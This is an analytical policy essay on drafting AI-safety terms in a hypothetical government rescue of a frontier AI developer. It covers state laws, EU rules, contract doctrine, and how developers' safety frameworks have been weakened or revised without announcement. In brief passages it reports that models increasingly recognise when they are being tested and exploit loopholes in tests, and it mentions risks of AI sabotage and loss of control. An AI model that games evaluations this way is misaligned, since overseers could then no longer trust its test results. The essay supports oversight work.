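California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer sued over harm from its model can cite an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive proof, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered auditors from offering the audits it covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*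 (2026).

The first Illinois audits could therefore take place a year before California's register becomes compulsory. A government negotiating a rescue in 2027 would have neither a register nor a body of completed audits to draw on, so it would have to write the auditor's qualifications into the agreement. It could copy the Illinois rules on independence almost word for word.

### Enforcement so far, and the federal position

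There is little enforcement to learn from. Latham & Watkins' July 2026 comparison of the three state laws mentions no case under SB 53, which had been in force for six months. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

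The state laws could also lose their force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed his advisers to propose legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Another order, in June 2026, set up a federal review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes that process as voluntary, so it does not displace the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that, for now, the three states have created a national standard in practice because developers operate in all of them. Congress could still override the state laws during a five-year loan.

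Federal law overrides SB 53, and so does any term in a developer's contract with a federal body that strictly conflicts with the act. A federal rescue agreement would be such a contract. For example, if the agreement required the developer to keep its revised framework confidential, the developer could stop publishing it without breaking California law. New York's act has no such exception, and neither do the operative sections of the Illinois act.

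A drafter who didn't know about this provision could weaken California's law. The agreement should therefore say that it leaves all state duties in place and that the developer must meet the stricter requirement where a contract term and a state law differ. It should also avoid blanket confidentiality terms.

Illinois lets a developer satisfy the state act by following an equivalent federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" that the state has designated. A rescue agreement is none of these, so a developer probably could not use one to avoid the audit the act requires.

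### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A developer can show that it meets those rules by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must comply with the act in some other way.

A company that signs the Code must keep a framework, record in a changelog how and why it has changed, and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming an update. European officials may therefore learn of a revision much sooner than the public in California does. The revision does not need their approval, and Zhu notes that neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to identify each change when they explain a revision.

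The Commission has much stronger remedies than the American states. It can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn, though only from the European market. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to enforce these rules with fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. But it can fine a developer only for infringing the act or defying the Commission. A developer's departure from its own framework would be evidence of an infringement, but the Commission would still have to prove the rest of its case. An American rescuer could not direct the Commission's enforcement.

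### Why developers keep two documents

A statute that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to choose carefully which document counts as that framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and said it would be the company's compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a "voluntary safety policy" describing what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI has had a similar pair of documents since May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

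It is reasonable for a company to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from its compliance document. A company penalized for every promise it misses will promise less, so a separate voluntary policy leaves it room to set ambitious goals. The compliance document can also follow the statute's list of subjects, which makes a regulator's work easier.

A developer's best-known commitments may be in its voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not enforce. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that developers cannot quietly abandon their safety practices as competition intensifies. Two months later it gave up its pledge to pause, which was in its voluntary policy. It did so openly, and SB 53 would not have stopped it even if the pledge had been in the document that the law enforces.

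Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research also concerned the voluntary policy. When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it listed the risks covered as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, but did not include automated research.

When Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework, it loosened their wording but put them in the document that California can enforce.

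The two-document arrangement might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework seem to fit that description, whatever their publishers call them. An attorney general could argue that both of a developer's documents are binding. The developer would answer that the statute requires only one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. The developer's reading looks somewhat stronger, because the duty is to publish "a" framework covering the listed subjects. Rescue terms can settle the matter by naming both documents.

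### Two negotiated instruments

The closest existing model for a safety term in a rescue is a set of written commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Because a charity controlled the business, the attorneys general could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to oppose it in return for the commitments, which Delaware recorded in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

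Under these commitments, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which the company's own rules would hold it back. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

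The negotiated undertakings are binding, and OpenAI cannot rewrite them alone. The attorneys general would enforce them in court under their general powers over charities, rather than by collecting a set fine. But OpenAI can still rewrite its Preparedness Framework alone, and the undertakings allow the committee to stop releases without requiring it to do so. The committee's independence is also limited, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect.

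The attorneys general had the same kind of leverage over OpenAI that a government has before it pays for a rescue. OpenAI needed something from them on a timetable, so it accepted limits that no statute imposed. They used this leverage mainly to decide who at OpenAI has the final say on safety, and on what grounds, rather than to write technical standards, which would have quickly become outdated.

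If the government rescued OpenAI by buying shares that came with board seats or a right to appoint directors, the purchase might dilute the nonprofit's control, on which the committee's authority depends. The rescue agreement should therefore explicitly preserve the committee's powers, and OpenAI should notify both attorneys general before signing it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence created no legal duty. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would suffer only embarrassment. The accord could still help a lender in a negotiation, because a chief executive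 who had signed it would find it awkward to object to the same measures in a contract.

### False promises to the public

Consumer-protection law covers promises in any document, including voluntary ones. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer would risk a similar case if it told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities but did not.

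The law is less suited to a promise that a developer withdraws before breaking it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information. The company later changed that policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. Those customers had provided their information in reliance on the old promise. Few people buy a chatbot subscription because the developer has promised to pause training at some future threshold, so it would be hard to show that withdrawing the promise had misled them about their purchase. Vague wording also protects the developer, since a promise to make "a significant effort" is difficult to prove false.

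A first offence typically leads to an order rather than a fine, and large penalties follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

SB 53 fills part of this gap by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not a consumer relied on them. The prohibition seems to cover both the voluntary policy and the compliance framework. It exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

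### What a rescue term could add

The state laws and consumer-protection law apply to a developer that breaks a promise still in force, but they do little about one that withdraws the promise first. If a company sees that its next model will cross a threshold and that the required safeguards will not be ready, it can raise the threshold, publish an honest justification and release the model. California's attorney general would then have no obvious violation to pursue. Developers have weakened, removed or moved commitments often enough to make this a realistic worry.

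A rescue agreement could close this gap by holding the developer to a safety framework it cannot change alone. It could let the government withhold an instalment of the rescue money before a release, instead of suing for $1 million afterwards. It could also start annual audits before 2028.

The agreement could also bind a new owner of the models, which state law may not do. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. A new company that bought the weights out of a bankruptcy and only sold access to them would arguably not meet that definition. Even if it did, it would have had no revenue in the previous year, so it would escape the framework duty unless it had a large affiliate. The agreement could cover this case by forbidding any transfer of the weights unless the buyer accepts the same safety duties, though a bankruptcy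 lawyer would need to check that the term would be enforceable in insolvency.

Other terms would mostly repeat the law. Developers in California must already publish and follow a framework, report on the risks of each new model and disclose serious incidents, and they must not punish employees who report dangers. Repeating these duties in the rescue terms would add a second enforcer and perhaps a better remedy, but it would create two versions of each duty for lawyers to compare. It is simpler to make a breach of the state duties a default and to require developers to send the government a copy of every report when they send it to the state.

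A clause requiring the developer to comply with "applicable law" would require less if Congress overrode the state statutes. The agreement should instead attach the text of those statutes as it stood on the day of signing, and make the duties in it contractual for as long as the agreement lasts.

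## Writing one fixed version into the agreement

A fixed-version clause binds the developer to one dated text of its framework. It is the quickest of the three designs to draft because the developer has already written the text. The drafter still has to choose the documents and the date, attach the exact text, list the commitments, sort them by strength of wording, and decide what to do with the weakly worded ones.

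### Documents, date and text

Attaching the main framework alone is rarely enough. In version 3.0 of its framework, for example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". A court could not tell from that phrase whether the company had dropped a control, so the agreement would also have to attach the Risk Report in which Anthropic describes its safeguards.

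Some of the relevant material is secret. Under version 2.2, the lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a model's ability to "significantly" help people who have a basic scientific education. A list of specific capabilities spells out what that word means. Anthropic treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. The government should obtain such a list before it signs the agreement and put it in a confidential annex.

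The choice of date can matter more than anything else in the clause. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic promises to pause training or withdraw a model in some circumstances. In version 3.0, of February 2026, it promises to delay only under conditions that concern its competitors, and most of the other firm commitments are about reporting. One is to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard, report the change, and still comply fully.

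The newer versions are stronger on outside scrutiny. When version 3.0 requires an external review, the reviewer sees a nearly complete Risk Report, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. Version 2.2 has nothing comparable. A government could bind Anthropic to the older text for safeguards and the newer one for reporting, but it would have to reconcile the two, since they use different reports and thresholds.

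The drafter should attach the file itself, including footnotes, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Version 2.2 also refers to Anthropic's Usage Policy and to outside security standards such as ISO 42001, which their publishers can revise. It makes sense to use the Usage Policy as it stood on the chosen date and to require the current edition of the outside standards.

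### What contract law requires

A contract can make another document part of its terms by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. In a 2008 case between Northrop Grumman and the United States, the federal appeals court that hears government contract disputes held that the contract must leave no real doubt about which document it refers to or whether the parties intended to incorporate it. A sentence that only mentions the developer's framework may not be enough to incorporate it.

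The drafter also has to choose between a fixed text and a text "as amended from time to time". If the agreement uses that phrase, the developer can change its duties to the government by posting a new file on its website. Its promise may even be what lawyers call illusory, meaning that it commits the developer to nothing. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in Blockbuster's website terms for this reason, because the company had kept the right to change the terms whenever it liked. A safer reference would be to "Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, attached as Schedule A, without any later amendment".

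A court must also be able to tell whether a party has broken its promise. In 1981 New York's highest court refused to enforce a lease renewal at a rent "to be agreed upon", because the lease gave no method for setting the rent. A promise that depends on safeguards the developer has yet to define could fail for the same reason.

Courts sometimes enforce loosely worded promises, though. When the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine brand, it promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high, then cut marketing because it was losing money. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that Falstaff had broken its promise, although the promise did not require Falstaff to bankrupt itself. A rescued AI developer would also be short of money and have a similar excuse for cutting its safety team. The agreement should state that cost does not excuse a breach of the safety duties.

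These cases involved ordinary commercial deals, and a court might read a rescue agreement differently. Courts often resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the contract. That rule could work against the government, because its lawyers would have drafted the agreement, even though the developer wrote the attached framework. The agreement can override the rule with a clause that applies the stricter reading wherever the framework is ambiguous.

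### How firmly developers commit themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much material a drafter would have. The study, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, with each of these four areas weighted equally.

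A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it omits the subject and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve would score only 54%.

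The researchers scored whether each framework describes the practices in a deliberately demanding benchmark, not how well the company designed them. Anthropic's score of 34% does not show what share of its promises a court would enforce. Scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so its ranking predates the February 2026 rewrite.

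The finding about wording is easier to trust, because anyone can check the quotations. Most of the frameworks make pausing discretionary, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Executives usually make the final decisions, and OpenAI's leaders can decide to accept whatever risk remains. Developers also tend to promise to develop safeguards later, without naming them.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, but ten scored at least 50% on explaining how the company decides whether a model goes ahead. A fixed-version clause would therefore give the government fairly clear procedures but very few limits on risk.

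This partly reflects what frameworks were for. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes their first goal as getting developers to work urgently on reducing risks. A company can set an ambitious target for that purpose without expecting to meet it every time. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit internal learning better than outside accountability.

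### Listing and sorting the commitments

The inventory should have one row for each promise, showing who must act, what triggers the duty, when it falls due and what evidence would prove compliance. The verb gives a first indication of strength. Version 2.2 contains the whole range:

| Wording | Example from Anthropic's version 2.2 | Effect if the agreement copies it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Every model must meet at least the ASL-2 standards, the company's baseline | A duty |
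| Will | Anthropic will notify a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | Probably a duty, though the company could call it a statement of plans |
| Aim to | Anthropic will aim to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or come close, by the time its models can do a wide range of 2–8 hour programming tasks | At most a duty to try |
| May | Anthropic may consult outside experts before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards | No duty |

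A definition can remove the doubt about "will" by stating that both "will" and "must" create obligations. The weaker promises need individual decisions. The drafter can:

- change the verb to "must", where the promise is important and the developer can keep it;
- turn the promise into a duty to report, so that a developer that "may" consult outside experts has to explain in writing each time it does not;
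- state that the promise does not bind, which at least prevents a later argument about it.

The government should give priority to turning weak promises about pausing, outside testing and security into duties. Rewriting every weak promise this way would be a mistake, because the developer would contest each change and the government has strong bargaining power for only a few weeks.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, wants regulators to replace phrases such as "may pause development if necessary" with actions defined in advance. Under the paper's model provision, a developer whose system reaches a given level must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" or not deploy it. The consequence is firmer, but "acceptable" is as vague as the wording it replaces, so a drafter who only changes "may" to "must" will have the same problem.

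### One passage, line by line

Section 6.2 of version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework covers cases where a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards but Anthropic cannot put them in place immediately. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the framework.

| What Anthropic wrote | What the government could enforce | What the drafter should change |
|---|---|---|
| It "will act promptly" to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels" | Little, since the text has no deadline and no measure of acceptable risk | Add a deadline and a test |
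| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance as the full standard | The condition that the assurance be the same | Require written evidence of it |
| They will share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The whole promise | Add a deadline and a copy for the government |
| If interim measures cannot adequately reduce the risk of deployment, it will withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one | The withdrawal, but only after someone finds the measures inadequate | Give that finding to the compliance judge |
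| If interim measures cannot adequately reduce the security risk, it will delete the model's weights | The deletion, subject to the same finding | Consider sealed storage as an alternative |
| It will not train a model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard is in place | The whole promise | Fix the measure of capability |
| It will "set expectations" with staff about possible pauses | Nothing useful | Leave it out |
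| Among adequate interim safeguards, it will choose those that least affect customers (a footnote) | A duty the government does not want | Exclude it |

Only the duty to share the plan and the ban on further training work more or less as written. The ban is more valuable, but the drafter still has to decide how to measure capability. Anthropic uses "effective compute", which expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. A new model counts as comparable if it has at least as much effective compute as the old one. Anthropic calls the measurement an open research question and says it may replace the metric, so the agreement should specify one calculation and a procedure for replacing it.

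Deleting the weights is the strictest measure in the passage, and a rescuer may not want it, because the weights could be the company's most valuable asset and the main security for the government's loan. The government might prefer the interim measure in the same passage, which is to store the weights on an isolated network, provided the network is secure enough.

Section 6.2 applies only when "we determine" that a model requires the ASL-3 safeguards, and "we" means Anthropic. If Anthropic never makes that determination, none of the section's duties begin. Replacing "we determine" with a reference to the compliance judge would help the government more than any other edit to the passage.

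### Clauses that undo the promise

The framework contains the developer's rights to change, interpret and depart from it. If the agreement attached the framework and required the developer to comply with all of it, those rights would become part of the contract too.

Version 2.2 lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the agreement incorporated this clause, Anthropic could amend the policy in the usual way and argue that the "fixed" text allowed the amendment. A court would probably prefer the agreement's explicit reference to one dated version, but one sentence in the agreement could prevent the dispute and save the government the legal fees.

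Other exceptions are less visible. Under a footnote in version 2.2, the company follows the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer when the policy is unintentionally ambiguous. Another footnote lets it lower the required safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI's rule that its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", could be even more damaging. If a government wrote that rule into the agreement, OpenAI could release a model with inadequate safeguards and claim that it had followed the framework because its leaders had accepted the risk.

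The agreement should therefore incorporate only the commitments in the inventory and list the excluded clauses by number. It should provide that its terms prevail over the attached text where they conflict. The developer can reasonably ask for flexibility in return, since a framework with no exceptions may be impossible to follow in an emergency. The government can allow for this by writing one short exception, which is safer than keeping the several that the developer wrote for itself.

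### Weakening the framework before signature

A developer that expects to need a rescue can remove the main commitments from its framework before negotiations begin. This would be easy, since its own board can approve the change and California requires only publication and a justification. The government would then write the weakened version into the agreement.

No developer is known to have done this, but developers have weakened their frameworks at times that suited them. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft framework of February 2025 with the version it issued that August. In the draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August it dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had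 released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

The agreement could bind the developer to the strongest version of its framework from the previous two years. This rule should cover every version in force at any time during those two years, including published drafts that the company presented as its policy. A rule limited to versions *published* in that period would miss the beta framework that OpenAI published in December 2023 and kept in force until April 2025.

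Assuming that the rule covers versions in force, the government would lose access to older commitments on these dates:

| Commitment or version | When the developer replaced it | Last signing date that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's beta framework | April 15, 2025 | April 15, 2027 |
| Anthropic's narrower exclusion of insiders | May 14, 2025 | May 14, 2027 |
| Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | September 2025 | September 2027 |
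| Anthropic's promises to pause in version 2.2 | February 24, 2026 | February 24, 2028 |

There may be no single strongest version. Anthropic's 2025 texts are stronger on pausing, but in April 2026 the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over outside reviews. In July it narrowed the group of employees who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. A government that wanted the strongest terms would have to choose the wording of each commitment separately. The result would be a policy that no company had ever followed as a whole, and some of its duties would overlap or conflict.

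Reviving an old commitment can also undo a sensible correction. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. It argued that someone seeking weapons advice was more likely to get around a model's restrictions than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. That argument has some force for weapons advice, but it does not address an employee who wants to sell the weights to a foreign government. A fair rule would apply the older wording unless the developer can show that the change did not increase risk, and would give the developer a few months to rebuild any safeguard it had dismantled.

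The two-year rule would also give developers a reason to promise less from the beginning if they knew that a future rescuer would apply it. The effect is probably small for companies that do not expect to fail, but the rule would work best if the government announced it only when negotiations began. The government could also require the developer to list every time it weakened its framework in the past two years, and could treat an incomplete list as a default.

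### Going out of date

The main objection to a fixed text is that it goes out of date, and a rescue loan could easily last five years. Version 2.2 was Anthropic's policy for only nine months. Between the February 2026 rewrite and July 8, the company issued four more versions. In two of them it redefined the threshold for automated AI research, and in one it redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

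Suppose that a government had bound Anthropic to the May 2025 text, and that it still applied in November 2026, when the company announced that it had met its current threshold for automated research. The 2025 text had two such thresholds, and a model reaches the lower one when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to meet the ASL-3 security standard and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue harmful goals of their own. Version 3.0 has no equivalent threshold, so the older text would have required more on this point.

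A model reaches the higher threshold when it can dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic defined this as two average years of progress within one year, whether "observed or projected". It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 training compute grew 4.2 times a year, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements after training added a factor of 3:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35 \qquad\qquad 35^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

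Anthropic rounded the second figure to about 1,000, so the test required roughly a thousandfold gain in a year. Whether the November announcement would have met it is unclear. The word "projected" could have covered the company's expectations about future models. But a thousandfold gain is far more than the 81-fold gain Anthropic used as an illustration in July 2026, because the illustration assumed slower progress in a normal year.

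If an Anthropic model had reached the higher threshold, the May 2025 text would have required "at minimum" the ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic had not written that standard and had said only that it would protect against theft of the model weights by state-level attackers. For the most serious weapons threshold, Anthropic only "expect[ed]" ASL-4 to apply. It did promise to describe the necessary safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached a threshold. The policy still contained no ASL-4 standard when Anthropic replaced this scheme in February 2026.

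Under a fixed-version clause, Anthropic would have had to write the missing standard before going further. A court could easily check whether it had done so, but could not easily object if the standard was lenient. The government could point to another passage, which allows Anthropic to deploy or even store a model only if the model is well below the next set of thresholds. Anthropic would reply that the passage only summarises other commitments. The agreement should settle this with a fallback. For example, it could bar the developer from releasing the model or training a more capable one until the compliance judge has accepted the missing standard.

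Tests named in a contract become outdated faster than thresholds do. For example, Anthropic's models already pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. A contract could still use such a test as a one-time warning, but the result could no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, failed for other reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score near a contractual limit could therefore be too low because of faulty checks, or too high because the model had already seen the problems.

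The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests, more often than before. Even with new problems, a model could pass a test that the developer ran exactly as the contract required and still have the dangerous capability.

This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a long contract, but a weaker one against fixing version 2.2. Anthropic had already stopped naming its tests in October 2024 because, it said, the most accurate ones changed too often. Version 2.2, from 2025, instead requires the company to argue that a model is far from a threshold, using whatever evidence is available at the time. Its weapons threshold compares a model's help with what people could find online in 2023, a baseline that does not change as models improve. Duties to notify the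 government, inform the board or protect employees who report violations would probably also remain suitable for the length of a loan.

The usual reply to the objection is that the agreement can treat the attached version as a minimum, which the developer could exceed without asking permission. The developer would keep revising its public framework, which California requires it to review every year, and would have to meet whichever text is stricter. This works well when the two texts differ in degree, such as when one requires more frequent tests or tighter security.

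A fixed version works less well when the new method is different in kind. Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold safety buffer in its testing and the use of 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities. The company later replaced both with more general requirements. If a contract had fixed the original text, Anthropic could have adopted better methods but would still have had to carry out the old ones. It might also be hard to tell which text is stricter. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced lists of controls for future models, which it considered "overly rigid", with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety. Depending on the quality of that argument, the resulting safeguards could be stronger than the old list required or much weaker.

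Officials would also be tempted to overlook breaches of obsolete duties. If the government repeatedly ignores breaches of the same duty, the developer may argue that the government has waived it. The agreement should therefore allow only written waivers, each limited to one occasion.

A floor also doesn't cover subjects the old text left out. The May 2025 version has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic put them on a list of capabilities to investigate, and promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record notable results. The company would be free to do more, but the government could not require more without adding a duty of its own.

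## Requiring government approval for changes

An approval clause avoids the main weakness of a fixed version, because the developer can replace an outdated method or threshold if the government consents. But officials then have to judge revisions for years, and they may do so slowly, without enough knowledge, or in their own interest.

There are precedents for plans that a company writes but cannot freely change. Operators of American nuclear plants write their own emergency plans, and banks that run short of capital write plans to rebuild it. Chrysler and General Motors wrote their own recovery plans to get federal money.

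### Which changes need consent

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), is the closest match. Adams explains in *Changes to 10 CFR 50.54(q) for Emergency Plans* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created the procedure so that plants could make minor edits, such as new telephone numbers, without asking for approval. A plant may change its emergency plan without NRC approval only if it has done, and kept, an analysis showing that the revised plan still meets the federal standards and that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. Otherwise it must apply to amend its licence, identifying the change and the reason for it. Within 30 days of putting a change into effect without approval, the plant must also report it.

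A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the plant less able to perform an "emergency planning function", meaning a capability or resource it needs to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency. Adams's examples include fewer staff per shift, longer waits for extra staff, and edits to the plant's triggers that would stop it from declaring an emergency. Editing the triggers in this way is much like raising a capability threshold in an AI developer's safety framework.

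A rescue agreement could list the functions of a safety framework in the same way: detecting dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights, limiting misuse, halting when necessary and letting outsiders check. It would be difficult to prove whether a change weakens these functions. A power plant's operator can time how long staff take to arrive, but a developer has no comparable measure of how much abolishing a committee would weaken its framework. The phrase "decrease in effectiveness" caused confusion even in the nuclear industry, and the NRC (2009) drew up a notice to clarify it.

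A neighbouring rule, on nuclear plants' quality-assurance programmes, has a test that is easier to apply. The plant needs approval if a change would reduce the *commitments* in the programme that the NRC accepted. The two tests give different answers on some of the revisions that AI developers have already made:

| Past change | Reduces a commitment? | Reduces effectiveness? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations (2024) | Yes | Arguable, since it wanted time for better tests |
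| Anthropic replaced its sixfold safety buffer with a general requirement (2024) | Yes | Depends on the new method |
| Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard (2025) | Yes | Probably |
| Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" (2025) | Yes | Hard to prove |
| Google DeepMind's research threshold stopped covering a model that "can" accelerate progress but has not (2025) | Yes | Yes |

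The agreement can use both tests at different stages. Whether the developer needs approval should depend on how a change affects its commitments, because anyone can check that by comparing the old and new texts. The government should then decide whether to approve the change by judging how effective the framework would be with it. Under this arrangement, Anthropic would have had to ask before doubling the interval between evaluations, and might well have received permission.

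The definition of a weakening should include moving a commitment to a document that does not bind, and adding an exception, even though an exception makes the text longer. It should also include changes that tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another. Zhu found that 54 of the 230 weakenings across all developers were of this mixed kind. If mixed changes were exempt from review, a developer could avoid ever needing consent by adding a small improvement to each weakening.

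The nuclear rule also shows what an approval clause misses. According to Adams, the change procedure applies only when the plant decides to alter the plan's wording. If the volunteer fire brigade named in the plan disbands, the plan becomes unrealistic without anyone changing it. The plant is still in breach if it does nothing, because it has a separate duty to "follow and maintain the effectiveness" of the plan. An AI developer could likewise dismiss most of its testing team without editing its framework. The rescue agreement therefore needs a duty to maintain the staff and equipment the framework depends on, as well as the rule about changes to the text.

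Another risk is that the company decides for itself whether it needs approval. A separate nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, requires approval for changes to the plant itself if, for example, they would cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011 after concluding that the main design changes did not need prior approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspections found unexpected wear in many others, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing chances to question the company's analysis. A full review might not have caught the design flaw, but the NRC would have examined the design before the generators were installed. A developer should therefore send the government every change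 to its safety framework before it takes effect, including changes it thinks need no approval.

### The list of changes

Officials can only review the changes they know about. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its framework, it published more than 14,000 words of explanation, in which Zhu counted only three separate items. The explanation fully identified 28 of the 86 material changes. Of the 56 changes that weakened the framework, 43 were wholly or partly unannounced. An official who relied on the explanation would have missed most of the changes that needed a decision.

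Longer explanations do not seem to help. Zhu found that, across the eight revisions that came with an account, developers who listed more separate items left fewer changes unannounced (a correlation of −0.58), while the number of words was more weakly related (−0.24). Eight cases are too few to establish either figure. Legal duties to explain revisions have not obviously helped either. The share of changes left unannounced was 60% in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but this comparison also rests on few cases, and the companies before and after were mostly different.

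The rescue agreement should require the developer to list every material change. Each entry should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. If the developer has moved a commitment, the entry should say where it now appears. The developer should also supply a redline so that officials can check the list for omissions, though they could not always tell from a redline alone whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker.

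The developer has to state the direction of a change because it knows why it made the change, while an official would have to work it out. The statement also puts the developer on record, so if it calls a change a clarification and later relies on the new wording to avoid a duty, the government can hold the original description against it.

The simplest way to enforce the list is to say in the agreement that any change missing from it has no effect under the agreement. The old wording would still bind the developer, giving it a strong reason to list every change. Honest disagreements about a change's direction will happen and should not count as defaults, but deliberately mislabeling a change should.

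### How much work this would be

Anthropic's rewrite is a good stress test because it was the largest revision Zhu traced. The estimate below relies on guesses about staff time. It allows two staff-days for a change that needs consent: half a day to compare the texts, a day to question the developer and weigh its evidence, and half a day to write the decision. It allows a quarter of a day for a change that needs only notice, to check that the developer has labelled it correctly.

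$$\text{All changes: } 86 \times 2 = 172 \text{ staff-days}$$

$$\text{Weakenings only: } (56 \times 2) + (30 \times 0.25) \approx 120 \text{ staff-days}$$

The same assumptions give these figures for other revisions:

| Revision | Material changes | Weakenings | Staff-days if all need consent | Staff-days if only weakenings do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 172 | 120 |
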